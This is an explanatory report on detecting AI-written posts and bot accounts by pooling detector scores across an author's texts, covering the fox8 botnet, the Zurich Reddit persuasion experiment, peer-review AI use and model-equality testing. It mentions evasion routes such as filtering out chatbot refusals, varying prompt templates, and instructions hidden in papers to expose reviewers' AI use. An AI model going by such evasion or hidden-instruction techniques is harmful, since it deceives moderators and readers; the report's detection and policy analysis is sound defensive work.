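Comparing the meaning of posts can also group people who simply agree with each other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that its false positives fell unevenly across political perspectives. Comparing posting schedules carries a similar risk. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) warns that ordinary institutions also keep regular hours, and that similar patterns alone don't establish a common operator. Even a correct link between accounts doesn't prove deception. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) points out that not everyone who runs several accounts has malicious aims.

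Pooling makes a grouping error more serious. Suppose a moderator groups 50 accounts with 20 posts each, but only 20 are automated and the other 30 belong to unrelated people. With the same weak score and a 1% false positive rate for groups, the pooled average would exceed the threshold about 99% of the time. If the moderator then banned the whole group, 30 people would lose their accounts. The group result is a reason to investigate each account, but it doesn't show which ones are automated.

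Using detector scores to choose the group creates another error. Suppose a moderator scores 1,000 human accounts with 20 independent posts each, then selects the 50 with the highest averages. Those 50 would score higher as a group than a typical group of machine accounts, purely because of how they were selected. Guo and colleagues avoid a similar problem by deciding what counts as evidence of manipulation before they look at any accounts. A moderator could likewise form groups from shared links or other evidence unrelated to the detector before pooling the scores.

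Linking accounts by writing style is particularly risky when many people use the same few AI models, because a moderator could mistake a chatbot's many users for a single operator. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, so two strangers who let the same chatbot polish their posts may end up with similar styles.

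## How well does pooling identify bots on social media?

Most of the accounts in the experiments so far were collections put together by researchers. Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested pooling on 1,140 accounts from a real botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control, that was active on Twitter in 2023. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.720 on single messages and 0.989 when they averaged its scores across each account's messages. The Binoculars detector improved much less, from 0.550 to 0.688.

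### How much averaging helped

The researchers trained this detector on their imitations of Reddit and Telegram users. To guide each imitation, a language model read up to ten of the user's conversations and wrote a short profile listing the languages they used and the topics they liked and disliked. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the imitations unless the user already wrote that way, so that a classifier couldn't rely on them.

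They then fine-tuned three multilingual language models (mBERT, RoBERTa and Gemma 3) to tell real messages from imitations. They tested these classifiers and several other detectors on Fox8-23, the dataset that contains the botnet. None of the detectors had seen this dataset in training. The table shows the AUROC for seven of them. The last column gives the estimated number of independent messages that would produce the same improvement.

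| Detector | One message | Whole account | Equivalent independent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT classifier | 0.720 | 0.989 | 15 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.714 | 0.972 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 classifier | 0.722 | 0.941 | 7 |
| Classifier using linguistic features | 0.602 | 0.907 | 26 |
| OSM-Det, trained on other social media text | 0.620 | 0.861 | 13 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 | 15 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 | 17 |

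The estimate uses the same formula as the earlier worked example with weak scores, so it assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread. For the mBERT classifier, an AUROC of 0.720 equals Φ(0.583) and one of 0.989 equals Φ(2.29), so the estimate is (2.29/0.583)², or about 15 messages.

By this measure, averaging helped Binoculars and the mBERT classifier about equally, making the gap between bots and humans about 3.9 times as large relative to the spread of the scores. Their results differ because Binoculars had a much smaller gap on single messages. The average bot message scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the average human message with Binoculars, compared with 0.82 with the mBERT classifier. Multiplying by 3.9 gives 0.7 standard deviations for Binoculars, which leaves a large overlap, and 3.2 for the mBERT classifier, which separates most accounts.

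The accounts averaged well over 100 tweets, so an equivalent of only fifteen independent messages suggests that scores from the same account had an intraclass correlation of about 0.06. Shorter histories give a similar value: with 20 messages per account, the mBERT classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.97, which corresponds to ten independent messages and an intraclass correlation of about 0.05. At these values, even an unlimited history would be equivalent to at most about 20 independent messages, and Binoculars would level off at an AUROC of about 0.7. These estimates are rough. The margin of error on the Binoculars score for single messages would by itself allow anything from 10 to 25 equivalent messages.

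The detectors ranked differently on single messages than on whole accounts. The Gemma classifier was slightly better than the other six detectors on single messages, but much worse than the mBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on whole accounts. The linguistic-features classifier was worse than OSM-Det on single messages but better on whole accounts.

On the imitations of Reddit and Telegram users, averaging raised AUROC from 0.969 to 0.993 for the RoBERTa classifier and from 0.665 to 0.754 for Binoculars. Those accounts had at most 20 real messages each, so there was less to average. Imitations by the larger of the two generating models were harder to detect, especially for Binoculars, whose AUROC on single messages was 0.607 for the larger model and 0.727 for the smaller. The RoBERTa classifier scored between 0.93 and 0.98 in 16 of the 17 languages, but only 0.73 in Chinese.

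### How the Fox8 botnet came to light

Fox8-23 exists because the botnet's operator didn't filter out ChatGPT's refusals. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" in posts from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers, rather than to bots.

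Some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. The researchers collected every account that linked to any of the three, 1,140 in all, and named the botnet "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, posted selfies taken from other people's pages and followed each other. Their recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model, and 81% of those were refusals to write harmful content.

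The refusals drew attention to the botnet, and the shared links identified its members. Pooled detector scores played no part. Botometer classified nearly all of the bots as human.

A bot from 2026 would probably be harder to detect. The fox8 accounts used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and apparently had a single operator, so their writing was more alike than that of bots in general. The dataset might also have missed an operator who filtered out refusals by keyword before posting. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that, for these reasons, detectors that do well on Fox8-23 may do poorly on current bots. For example, Binoculars did no better than chance on single posts from the fine-tuned models that Dawkins and colleagues tested.

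The humans in Fox8-23 also posted in a different period from the bots and mostly about different topics, which may make the test easier. A harder test would use people who were posting about cryptocurrency in 2023. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends this kind of comparison, with human users who post as often as bots do. It also recommends training detectors on older data and testing on newer data, or training on one platform and testing on another.

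### From a balanced test to a whole platform

Half of the accounts in Fox8-23 are bots, a far higher share than on a real platform. Yang and Menczer saw the effect of this difference when they tried pooling. They ran a detector that OpenAI has since withdrawn on each tweet and averaged the scores for each account. These averages had a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6 for bots, compared with a mean of 48.6 and a standard deviation of 9.7 for humans.

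The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines the share of bots that are flagged with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and a perfect score is 1. If the averages are normally distributed, this threshold flags 97% of the bots and 34% of the humans. On a balanced dataset, those rates give the reported F1 score.

The researchers then applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts and flagged 815 of them (41%). When they manually checked the 250 accounts with the highest average scores, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had only one or two short tweets, and even "thank you" scored above 60. Averages over so few tweets vary a lot, so ranking by average score tends to put accounts with few tweets at the top.

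Even a much better rule can flag more humans than bots when bots are rare. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, and a rule catches 90% of the bots. The table gives the results for two false positive rates and two numbers of bots.

| Bots on the platform | False positive rate | Bots flagged | People flagged | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (2%) | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
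| 20,000 (2%) | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 95% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

If 2% of accounts are bots and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human accounts, a moderator who bans every flagged account bans about one person for every two bots. If only 0.1% of accounts are bots, the moderator bans eleven people for every bot.

A high AUROC doesn't rule out this outcome. A detector could give 1.1% of people higher scores than every bot, and all other people lower scores than every bot. Its AUROC would be 0.989, the same as the mBERT classifier's, but on the platform with 2% bots, it would have to flag 10,780 people before it caught a single bot. Another detector with the same AUROC might give 1.1% of bots lower scores than every person, and all other bots higher scores than every person. It could catch 19,780 bots on that platform without flagging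 any people.

A real detector lies somewhere between these extremes. If the mBERT classifier's account averages are normally distributed with equal spread, it catches 82% of bots at a false positive rate of 1% and 56% at 0.1%. The lower rate would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged from 9,800 to 980, but it would also reduce the number of bots caught from about 16,400 to 11,200.

Confirming such a low false positive rate takes many human accounts. Even if a rule flags none of 3,000 random human accounts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.1% (with 95% confidence). Fox8-23 has only 1,140 human accounts, so wrongly flagging one of them gives a rate of almost 0.1%. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their models for automated bans, and that a person should review any penalty.

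Combining text with other evidence can reduce the number of people flagged. In the example with 2% bots and 1% false positives, suppose half of all bots post in an unusual rhythm, compared with 5% of people, and that the rhythm is unrelated to the text score. Requiring both signals would flag 9,000 bots and 490 people, so 95% of flagged accounts would be bots, but the moderator would miss half of the bots that the text rule caught. The gain would be smaller if the same people tended to show both signals, for example because they polish posts with a chatbot and publish them with a scheduling tool.

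### Posting rhythm and changes in behavior

Posting behavior leaves a record that doesn't depend on wording. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) uses a system called BLOC to convert each account's history into a string of symbols. T stands for an original post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. The history of an account that replies, waits, posts, waits and then reposts is written as "p.T.r". A similar string records whether each post contains text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.

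The method cuts each string into segments, such as sessions of activity between long pauses, and measures how much behavior changes from one segment to another. One of its measures uses file compression, as TRACE-Bot does for posting sequences. If C(x) is the compressed size of segment x, the distance between x and y is

(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

where xy is the two segments joined together. Suppose each segment compresses to 100 bytes. If the joined string compresses to 110 bytes, the segments are very similar and the distance is 0.1. If it compresses to 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9.

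People's behavior changed moderately over time. Some bots repeated themselves almost exactly, while others changed abruptly, perhaps because an operator had given the account a new purpose. The researchers summarized each account's distances in 20 numbers and classified the account by comparing it with the most similar labelled accounts. This method achieved an F1 of 0.86 on a collection of 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans. Botometer, which uses many more features, reached 0.92.

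On the fox8 accounts, two simpler methods worked better than the behavior-change method, which had an F1 of 0.94. Looking for accounts that reposted the same material gave an F1 of 0.99, as did looking for accounts active at the same times. Looking for shared hashtags gave only 0.34, because it found about a fifth of the bots.

The methods ranked differently on 32 influence campaigns on Twitter. The behavior-change method averaged 0.88, activity times 0.76, and shared reposts 0.53. Other operators evidently coordinate in less obvious ways than fox8's operator, so a method that is nearly perfect on fox8 can miss many other campaigns.

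The average of 0.88 probably overstates how well the method would find a new campaign. The researchers tested one account at a time, with the rest of its campaign among the labelled examples. They found that accounts within a campaign changed their behavior in similar ways, while campaigns differed from each other. A moderator facing a new campaign would have no labelled accounts from it. Some campaigns also employ people, so unusual behavior doesn't show that a language model wrote the posts.

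### Profile data and network links

A platform also records when an account was created, how many followers it has and how complete its profile is. *Account-history features for social bot detection in the era of large language models* (Katyal, 2026) argues that such data should be the main evidence against bots, because operators can easily change what an account posts but not its history. In tests on 2,432 Twitter accounts, a classifier using account data had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one using content and 0.981 for one using both.

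This comparison provides little evidence about pooled text because the content classifier received only the profile description and one sampled post per account. It used simple counts, such as the number of words, links and hashtags. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and the experiment only simulated a language model. Katyal removed excess links, hashtags and capital letters from bots' posts, which lowered the content classifier's AUROC from 0.842 to 0.785.

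The human accounts were also unusual. Twitter had verified 46% of them, and they had gained an average of 741 followers a day, so the sample must have included many celebrities. Telling bots from celebrities is easier than telling them from ordinary users. Even so, the classifier using account data wrongly flagged 14 of 416 humans (3.4%) in a separate test. At that rate, about 33,000 people would be wrongly flagged on the platform with 2% bots.

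Account data have become weaker evidence since 2018. Katyal points out that X, formerly Twitter, now sells verification and that operators can buy old accounts. Age would not have exposed the fox8 botnet, because most of its accounts were more than seven years old and, on average, they were slightly older than the human accounts in Katyal's data.

Network links were more useful against fox8. Each bot followed about 13 others in the botnet on average, and these counts varied much less than they do among ordinary users. The bots were also about twelve times as likely to reply to each other as accounts in a comparison group that had posted the same telltale phrase. But operators can change whom their bots follow. In *BotDMM*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore track an account's tweets and follow links over successive periods rather than only its latest state. They combine this history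 with profile data to distinguish people, traditional bots and bots that use language models. They report that their system outperforms earlier methods.

Using more kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee accurate detection. Zhao and Qi (2026), in *MAG-Bot*, gave language models the profile data, activity statistics and recent tweets of each of 585 accounts from TwiBot-22, a large Twitter dataset. A single model classified 58% of the accounts correctly, and a system of several specialized agents classified 70% correctly. The reported scores imply that about 421 of the accounts were bots, so labeling every account a bot would have been 72% accurate. They also imply that the system of agents wrongly flagged around 60% of the human accounts.

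### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the best-known recent case, a University of Zurich team used AI-written comments from November 2024 to March 2025 to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Some comments claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, which hid their posts from everyone else, while the other 13 stayed active.

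The researchers attributed the bans to Reddit's automated spam filters, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. A spam filter can react to a new account's activity whether a person or an AI writes its posts, so the bans aren't evidence that Reddit recognized AI writing. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company learned of the experiment only after it ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

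The remaining accounts became known because the researchers disclosed them. The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the researchers contacted them in March 2025 and gave them a list of accounts. The researchers' draft paper said that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

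*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 of the accounts, with a median length of 226 words. Pooling would have had about 46 comments, or roughly 10,000 words, per account. Much of the difficulty with tweets is that they are short, so these comments should have been considerably easier to detect.

On the other hand, the team's methods for making the comments persuasive also made them harder to detect than ordinary chatbot output. It used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, plus a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's mind. For each post, the system generated 16 replies and used a language model to choose the best. The archive doesn't show which model wrote which comment, but a detector that looks for one model's style might have matched only some of an account's comments. Running detectors on this archive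 and on the histories of regular forum members would show whether pooling could have exposed the accounts.

A moderator could also have checked whether the claims in an account's comment history contradicted each other. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of comments, or about 20 per account, made claims about the writer's own identity or experience. Like pooling, this check uses many posts to judge one account, but it doesn't require a detector score, and better imitation of human style wouldn't remove any contradictions.

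### Other ways that accounts give themselves away

A company that provides a language model can see what its customers ask the model to write, so it doesn't need a text detector to find someone requesting hundreds of political comments. Jaidka and Ahmed cite threat reports about attempts to use language models to generate comments and fake personas for covert influence, and note that some of these campaigns failed to gain traction. Providers can't monitor an operator who runs an open model on private hardware.

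Comment volume exposed four accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the platform's total, and concludes from several kinds of evidence that one person controlled all four.

In that case, comments by the same author were less alike for the four accounts (average similarity 0.157) than for the baseline (0.258). A moderator who expected one operator's comments to be unusually alike would have cleared the accounts. The researchers suggest that the operator used many different prompt templates, which take little effort to write and can defeat a test for repetitive content.

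### Labels and identity checks

Platforms can also ask bots to identify themselves. Reddit has voluntary guidelines called "Bottiquette", and many automated accounts follow them by putting "bot" in their names or adding a notice to their comments. *Pioneering Bot Detection on Polish Reddit at the Comment Level* (Matyjaszek, 2026) used such clues to collect 40,791 comments from Polish communities. Bots made up 29% of the accounts in this dataset and wrote 58% of the comments. These shares don't apply to Reddit as a whole, because the search favored accounts that mentioned bots.

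Accounts openly labelled as bots are useful for training detectors, but they may write very differently from accounts that pose as people. Some also mix automated and manual posts. Matyjaszek found only four such accounts in the dataset, but many more when checking the bots' live profiles.

Mandatory labelling depends on operators obeying the rule or on someone catching those who don't. The rules of r/changemyview already banned undisclosed AI content, and OpenAI's usage policies require customers to tell people when they are interacting with an automated system. The Zurich team knew it was breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that it hadn't technically broken the rule against bots because a person had reviewed and posted each comment.

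An identity check might not have stopped the team either. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) cites a March 2026 news report that Reddit might soon ask to see users' faces to keep AI bots out. A face check can show that a person is present when the account is verified, but not who writes its posts afterwards. It could still make large botnets more expensive if the platform limits how many accounts each person can verify.

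Checks of this kind could make pooled scores more useful, because a platform could act on them without banning anyone. Yang and Menczer mention a proposal that would require platforms to challenge an account to prove its content is organic before showing that content to a large audience. In the example with 2% bots and 1% false positives, the 9,800 people wrongly flagged would have to complete a check instead of losing their accounts.

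## Where else are many texts by one author available?

Schools, conferences, shops and publishers also hold several texts by the same author. These texts are usually fewer but longer than those on a social media platform. The table gives typical numbers and the assumption most likely to fail in each setting.

| Texts | Who holds them | Texts per author | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's essays over a term | The school or university | A handful | The student writes like the people whose texts set the threshold |
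| A reviewer's reports for one conference | The organizers | About 5 | Machine-like wording means forbidden AI use |
| A customer's product reviews | The shop | One to hundreds | All of an author's reviews come from one account |
| A news site's articles | Anyone who visits the site | Hundreds or more | One source wrote them all |
| Comments on a government consultation | The government agency | Usually one | Similar comments have the same author |
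| The chapters of a book | The publisher and every buyer | Ten or more | One author wrote every chapter |

The number for conferences comes from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 90,822 reviews by 17,310 reviewers in the conference's main track.

Product reviews are most like social media posts. A shop can pool the reviews from one customer's account, but a seller can spread fake praise over many accounts. The shop then has to pool all reviews of the seller's products, including those by real customers. A high average detector score would suggest that AI wrote some of the reviews, but not which ones.

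News sites offer the most text, and anyone can collect it. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 count of over 700 unreliable AI-generated news sites in 15 languages. An ordinary newsroom has many writers and may republish agency stories, so pooling its articles can at best show how much of the text AI wrote.

Pooling texts by author hardly works for public consultations, because most people send only one comment. An agency can compare comments with each other, but hundreds of nearly identical comments may come from hundreds of real people, because campaign groups often give their supporters a template. The agency would learn more by asking a sample of the named senders whether they sent the comments than by running a style test.

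### Books by AI ghostwriters

A single book can contain more text than an account's entire post history. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, had ten language models write 325 books averaging 49,000 words. Their method, TRACE, runs a book through GPT-2 and measures how uncertain GPT-2 is about each next token. It then maps how often one level of uncertainty follows another. TRACE attributes the book to the model whose known books have the most similar map, or to no model if none is similar enough.

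In a test on books by ten human authors, the two versions of TRACE that use uncertainty attributed none of them to a model. But "no match" is also the correct answer for a book by an unfamiliar model, and for such books the better version had an F1 of only 0.54. A publisher who gets this answer therefore can't tell whether a person or a new model wrote the book. The human books came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly offers old books that are out of copyright. Ten authors are also too few to establish a low false positive rate, because even with no errors the true rate could be as high as 26%.

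Performance levelled off at about 10,000 tokens, or nearly 300 short posts. A publisher could therefore test a few chapters at a time to look for a change of author. However, Shetty and colleagues tested only books with a single author.

### Estimating a share without accusing anyone

A conference can pool reviews by thousands of people to estimate how much of the text AI wrote, without judging any individual reviewer.

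Liang and colleagues treat the sentences in a collection of reviews as draws from a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where P is the distribution of human sentences, Q is the distribution of AI sentences, and α is the share written by AI. To estimate P, they counted how many sentences contained each adjective in reviews from before ChatGPT. To estimate Q, they did the same with reviews that they had a language model write. They then chose the α that makes the observed sentences x₁, …, xₙ most probable, by maximizing

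Σ log((1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)).

As a simplified example using only one word, suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 1.9% of the 10,000 sentences under study. Solving 0.01(1 − α) + 0.10α = 0.019 gives an AI-written share of α = 10%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate is fairly precise for the whole collection, but the word is almost useless for judging one sentence, because a sentence that contains it has only a 53% chance of being AI-written.

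The researchers applied the method to four AI conferences, with these estimates of the share of sentences that AI had written or substantially modified:

| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% (2023) | 10.6% (2024) |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% (2022) | 9.1% (2023) |
| CoRL | 2.4% (2022) | 6.5% (2023) |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% (2023) |

The values in the "before" column should be close to zero, so they indicate how large the method's error is. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant increase. Using ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar barely changed the estimate, but full sentences that it expanded from a reviewer's outline counted as AI text. The figures therefore measure how often AI supplied the wording, including when the judgment came from a person.

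The mixture estimate assumes that human vocabulary stays the same. If reviewers start using "commendable" more often because they have seen it in AI text, the estimate will rise even if they write every word themselves.

### Counting flagged posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, used a simpler method on about 2.4 million posts. They trained a detector, OSM-Det, and counted the posts it flagged.

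| Platform | January 2022 | Latest figure | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
| Quora | 2.06% | about 20% (autumn 2024) | 1.36% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

Quora's share peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and then fell by about half.

A raw count of posts flagged as AI includes false positives, which matter most when AI text is rare. If OSM-Det catches 98% of AI posts, the correction for estimating an account's share of machine posts lowers Reddit's figure from 2.45% to about 0.8%, but Medium's only from 37.03% to 36.6%. Reddit's true share could be higher, because OSM-Det may miss many short comments. It also did poorly on single tweets from the fox8 botnet.

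Sun and colleagues also checked every article by 1,000 Medium authors who had each published at least ten. Among those with 1,000 followers or fewer, the detector flagged 54% of an author's articles on average. The researchers chose the 1,000 from authors with flagged articles, so this average is a poor guide to Medium authors in general. But it suggests that many people who use AI don't use it for everything they publish.

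### Newer estimates for peer review

More recent estimates are much higher, though they depend heavily on the detector. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites the detection company Pangram's finding that AI generated over 21% of about 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's EditLens on the reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews refined by AI, while Sem-Detect classified 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. Both detectors classified most of the reviews as involving AI, but they differed on how many AI had written entirely.

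ICML 2026 provides a comparison between three ways of measuring AI use among reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use language models:

- **Hidden phrases:** The instructions that the organizers hid in submitted papers exposed AI use in about 1.5% of reviews. Agarwal and colleagues say that this method may catch only careless reviewers who give the paper to a language model and paste its answer.
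- **Survey:** In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. The survey excluded people whom the hidden phrases had already exposed.
- **Detector:** Pangram classified only 48% of a sample of reviews as fully human-written. These came from reviewers whom the organizers had randomly assigned to the ban.

The true level of rule-breaking is therefore very uncertain, but the effect of the ban is clearer. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that allowed some AI help, and Pangram classified 35% of their reviews as fully human-written. Random assignment makes these reviewers similar on average to those under the ban, so a detector's bias against certain writers should affect both groups about equally. The difference of 13 percentage points between the groups is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use, even if both percentages are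 wrong.

### Testing which model a company is serving

Customers can also pool outputs to check whether a company is serving the language model it advertises. Many companies offer models through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. To save money, a provider might secretly compress the model by storing its numbers at lower precision.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts to a model's API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers with a two-sample test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "the train was late" and "the bus was late" match in three of four positions.

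In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It always detected a completely different model, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the version Meta released. At a false positive rate of 5%, chance would produce only one or two such results.

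The test avoids most of the problems of judging a social media account. The tester, unlike a moderator, chooses the prompts, can request as many independent answers as needed, and has a copy of the model for comparison. But a difference between the provider's answers and the copy's doesn't prove deception, because an error in the provider's software can also change the answers.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a later alternative that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. This method ranks that answer against about 100 answers from the trusted model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

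### Should an accusation require several texts?

The case for requiring several texts is strong if a detector's errors are independent. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on human-written reviews that a language model had only polished, a use many conferences allow. Pangram flagged 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, compared with 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and none of the unpolished human reviews.

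Suppose all 17,310 ICML reviewers write five reviews each and have a model polish them, as the rules allow. The table shows how many of them the organizers would wrongly accuse if an accusation required one, two or three flagged reviews. The middle column assumes independent errors, and the last column assumes that Pangram always flags the same 3.1% of people.

| Flags required | Independent errors | Same people always flagged |
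|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,520 | 537 |
| 2 | 156 | 537 |
| 3 | 5 | 537 |

If the detector's errors are independent, requiring three flags almost eliminates false accusations and still catches nearly everyone who has AI write all five reviews. It misses people who use AI for only one or two. If the detector wrongly flags the same people every time, requiring more texts doesn't protect them, because combining results doesn't remove the detector's bias.

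The real situation probably lies between these extremes, but Saha and colleagues' data can't show where. They raise this problem in discussing the 2026 position paper track at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. NeurIPS had Pangram score short passages of each paper separately, and it flagged every passage in 273 of 969 papers. The organizers, who also considered authors' declarations of AI use and patterns in their submissions, eventually rejected 178 papers for substantial AI use. If errors were independent, a paper that AI had only polished would almost never have more than half of its passages flagged. But an author's style could trigger the detector throughout a paper.

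The same applies to students. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports that a University at Buffalo student faced accusations over three assignments. If one detector flagged all three, those flags are much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found much higher flag rates for research abstracts outside science and engineering than within those fields. The gap doesn't prove bias, but a university should check whether a threshold treats historians and physicists equally before using it for all departments.

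Comparing students' writing with their own earlier work largely cancels out any bias that is constant for each student. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends combining take-home essays with supervised writing and checking whether the two are consistent. Differences still need careful interpretation, since people write differently under time pressure and without reference books.

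### Review and appeal

Even a correct verdict on authorship may not show that someone broke a rule. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English, which many conferences permit. The other breaks the rules by pasting a confidential paper into a public chatbot, but writes every word of the review personally. A text detector would be more likely to flag the first review.

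One proposal is for conferences to decide in advance how many false accusations they will tolerate and to treat detector results as evidence for a person to weigh. A report should state the estimated probability of a violation and the kinds of text for which the estimate is reliable. If the evidence is weak, as it may be for short texts with no other records, the system should be able to return no verdict.

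Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence to check beyond the text itself, since people in the fine-tuned tweet study did only slightly better than guessing. ICML's staff could confirm that both hidden phrases appeared in a review and rule out innocent explanations. For an essay, a teacher can examine drafts and editing history or ask the student to explain the argument. A pooled score may be a good reason to request this evidence, but it doesn't justify a penalty on its own. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, likewise says its score shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student.

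The accused also need a way to challenge the result. According to Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a US court ruled in January 2026 that a student's lawsuit against Adelphi University could proceed. The court concluded that the university had ignored the student's evidence and so prevented a "meaningful appeal". In a separate case, a Minnesota court sided with a university.

HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) discusses four complaints by students accused of AI misconduct, which Britain's national complaints body published in July 2025. The body upheld three of them at least in part. The cases show that an independent appeal can correct a university's wrong decision, but four selected cases aren't enough to estimate how often universities make such mistakes.

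### The cost to privacy

Tools that recognize a machine's style can also identify people, even those who have written little. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that developers often train style representations on authors with fewer than 100 documents. A platform that computes a style vector for each account to find bots could also use those vectors to link someone's anonymous account to one under their real name.

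The danger to an anonymous author depends on how many candidates there are. If a matching rule wrongly links one in 100,000 pairs of unrelated accounts, a search of a million accounts would produce about ten false matches, so it would rarely identify the author with confidence. But an employer who used the same rule to compare an anonymous critic with 50 employees would have a 0.05% chance of any false match. Anonymous authors are therefore most at risk when their readers can already guess at a short list of names.

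Peer reviewers are in a similar position, because few people may be qualified to review a specialized paper. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers without names, and an outsider could compare a review's style with papers by likely reviewers. Pooling several reviews by the same person would make this easier, but outsiders usually don't know which reviews have the same author. Organizers do know, so they should keep that information private even after removing the names.

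A platform can reduce the risk by deleting the style vectors and keeping only a detector score for each post, which reveals far less about who wrote it. But without the vectors, the platform can't use one exposed bot's style to find the rest of its network.
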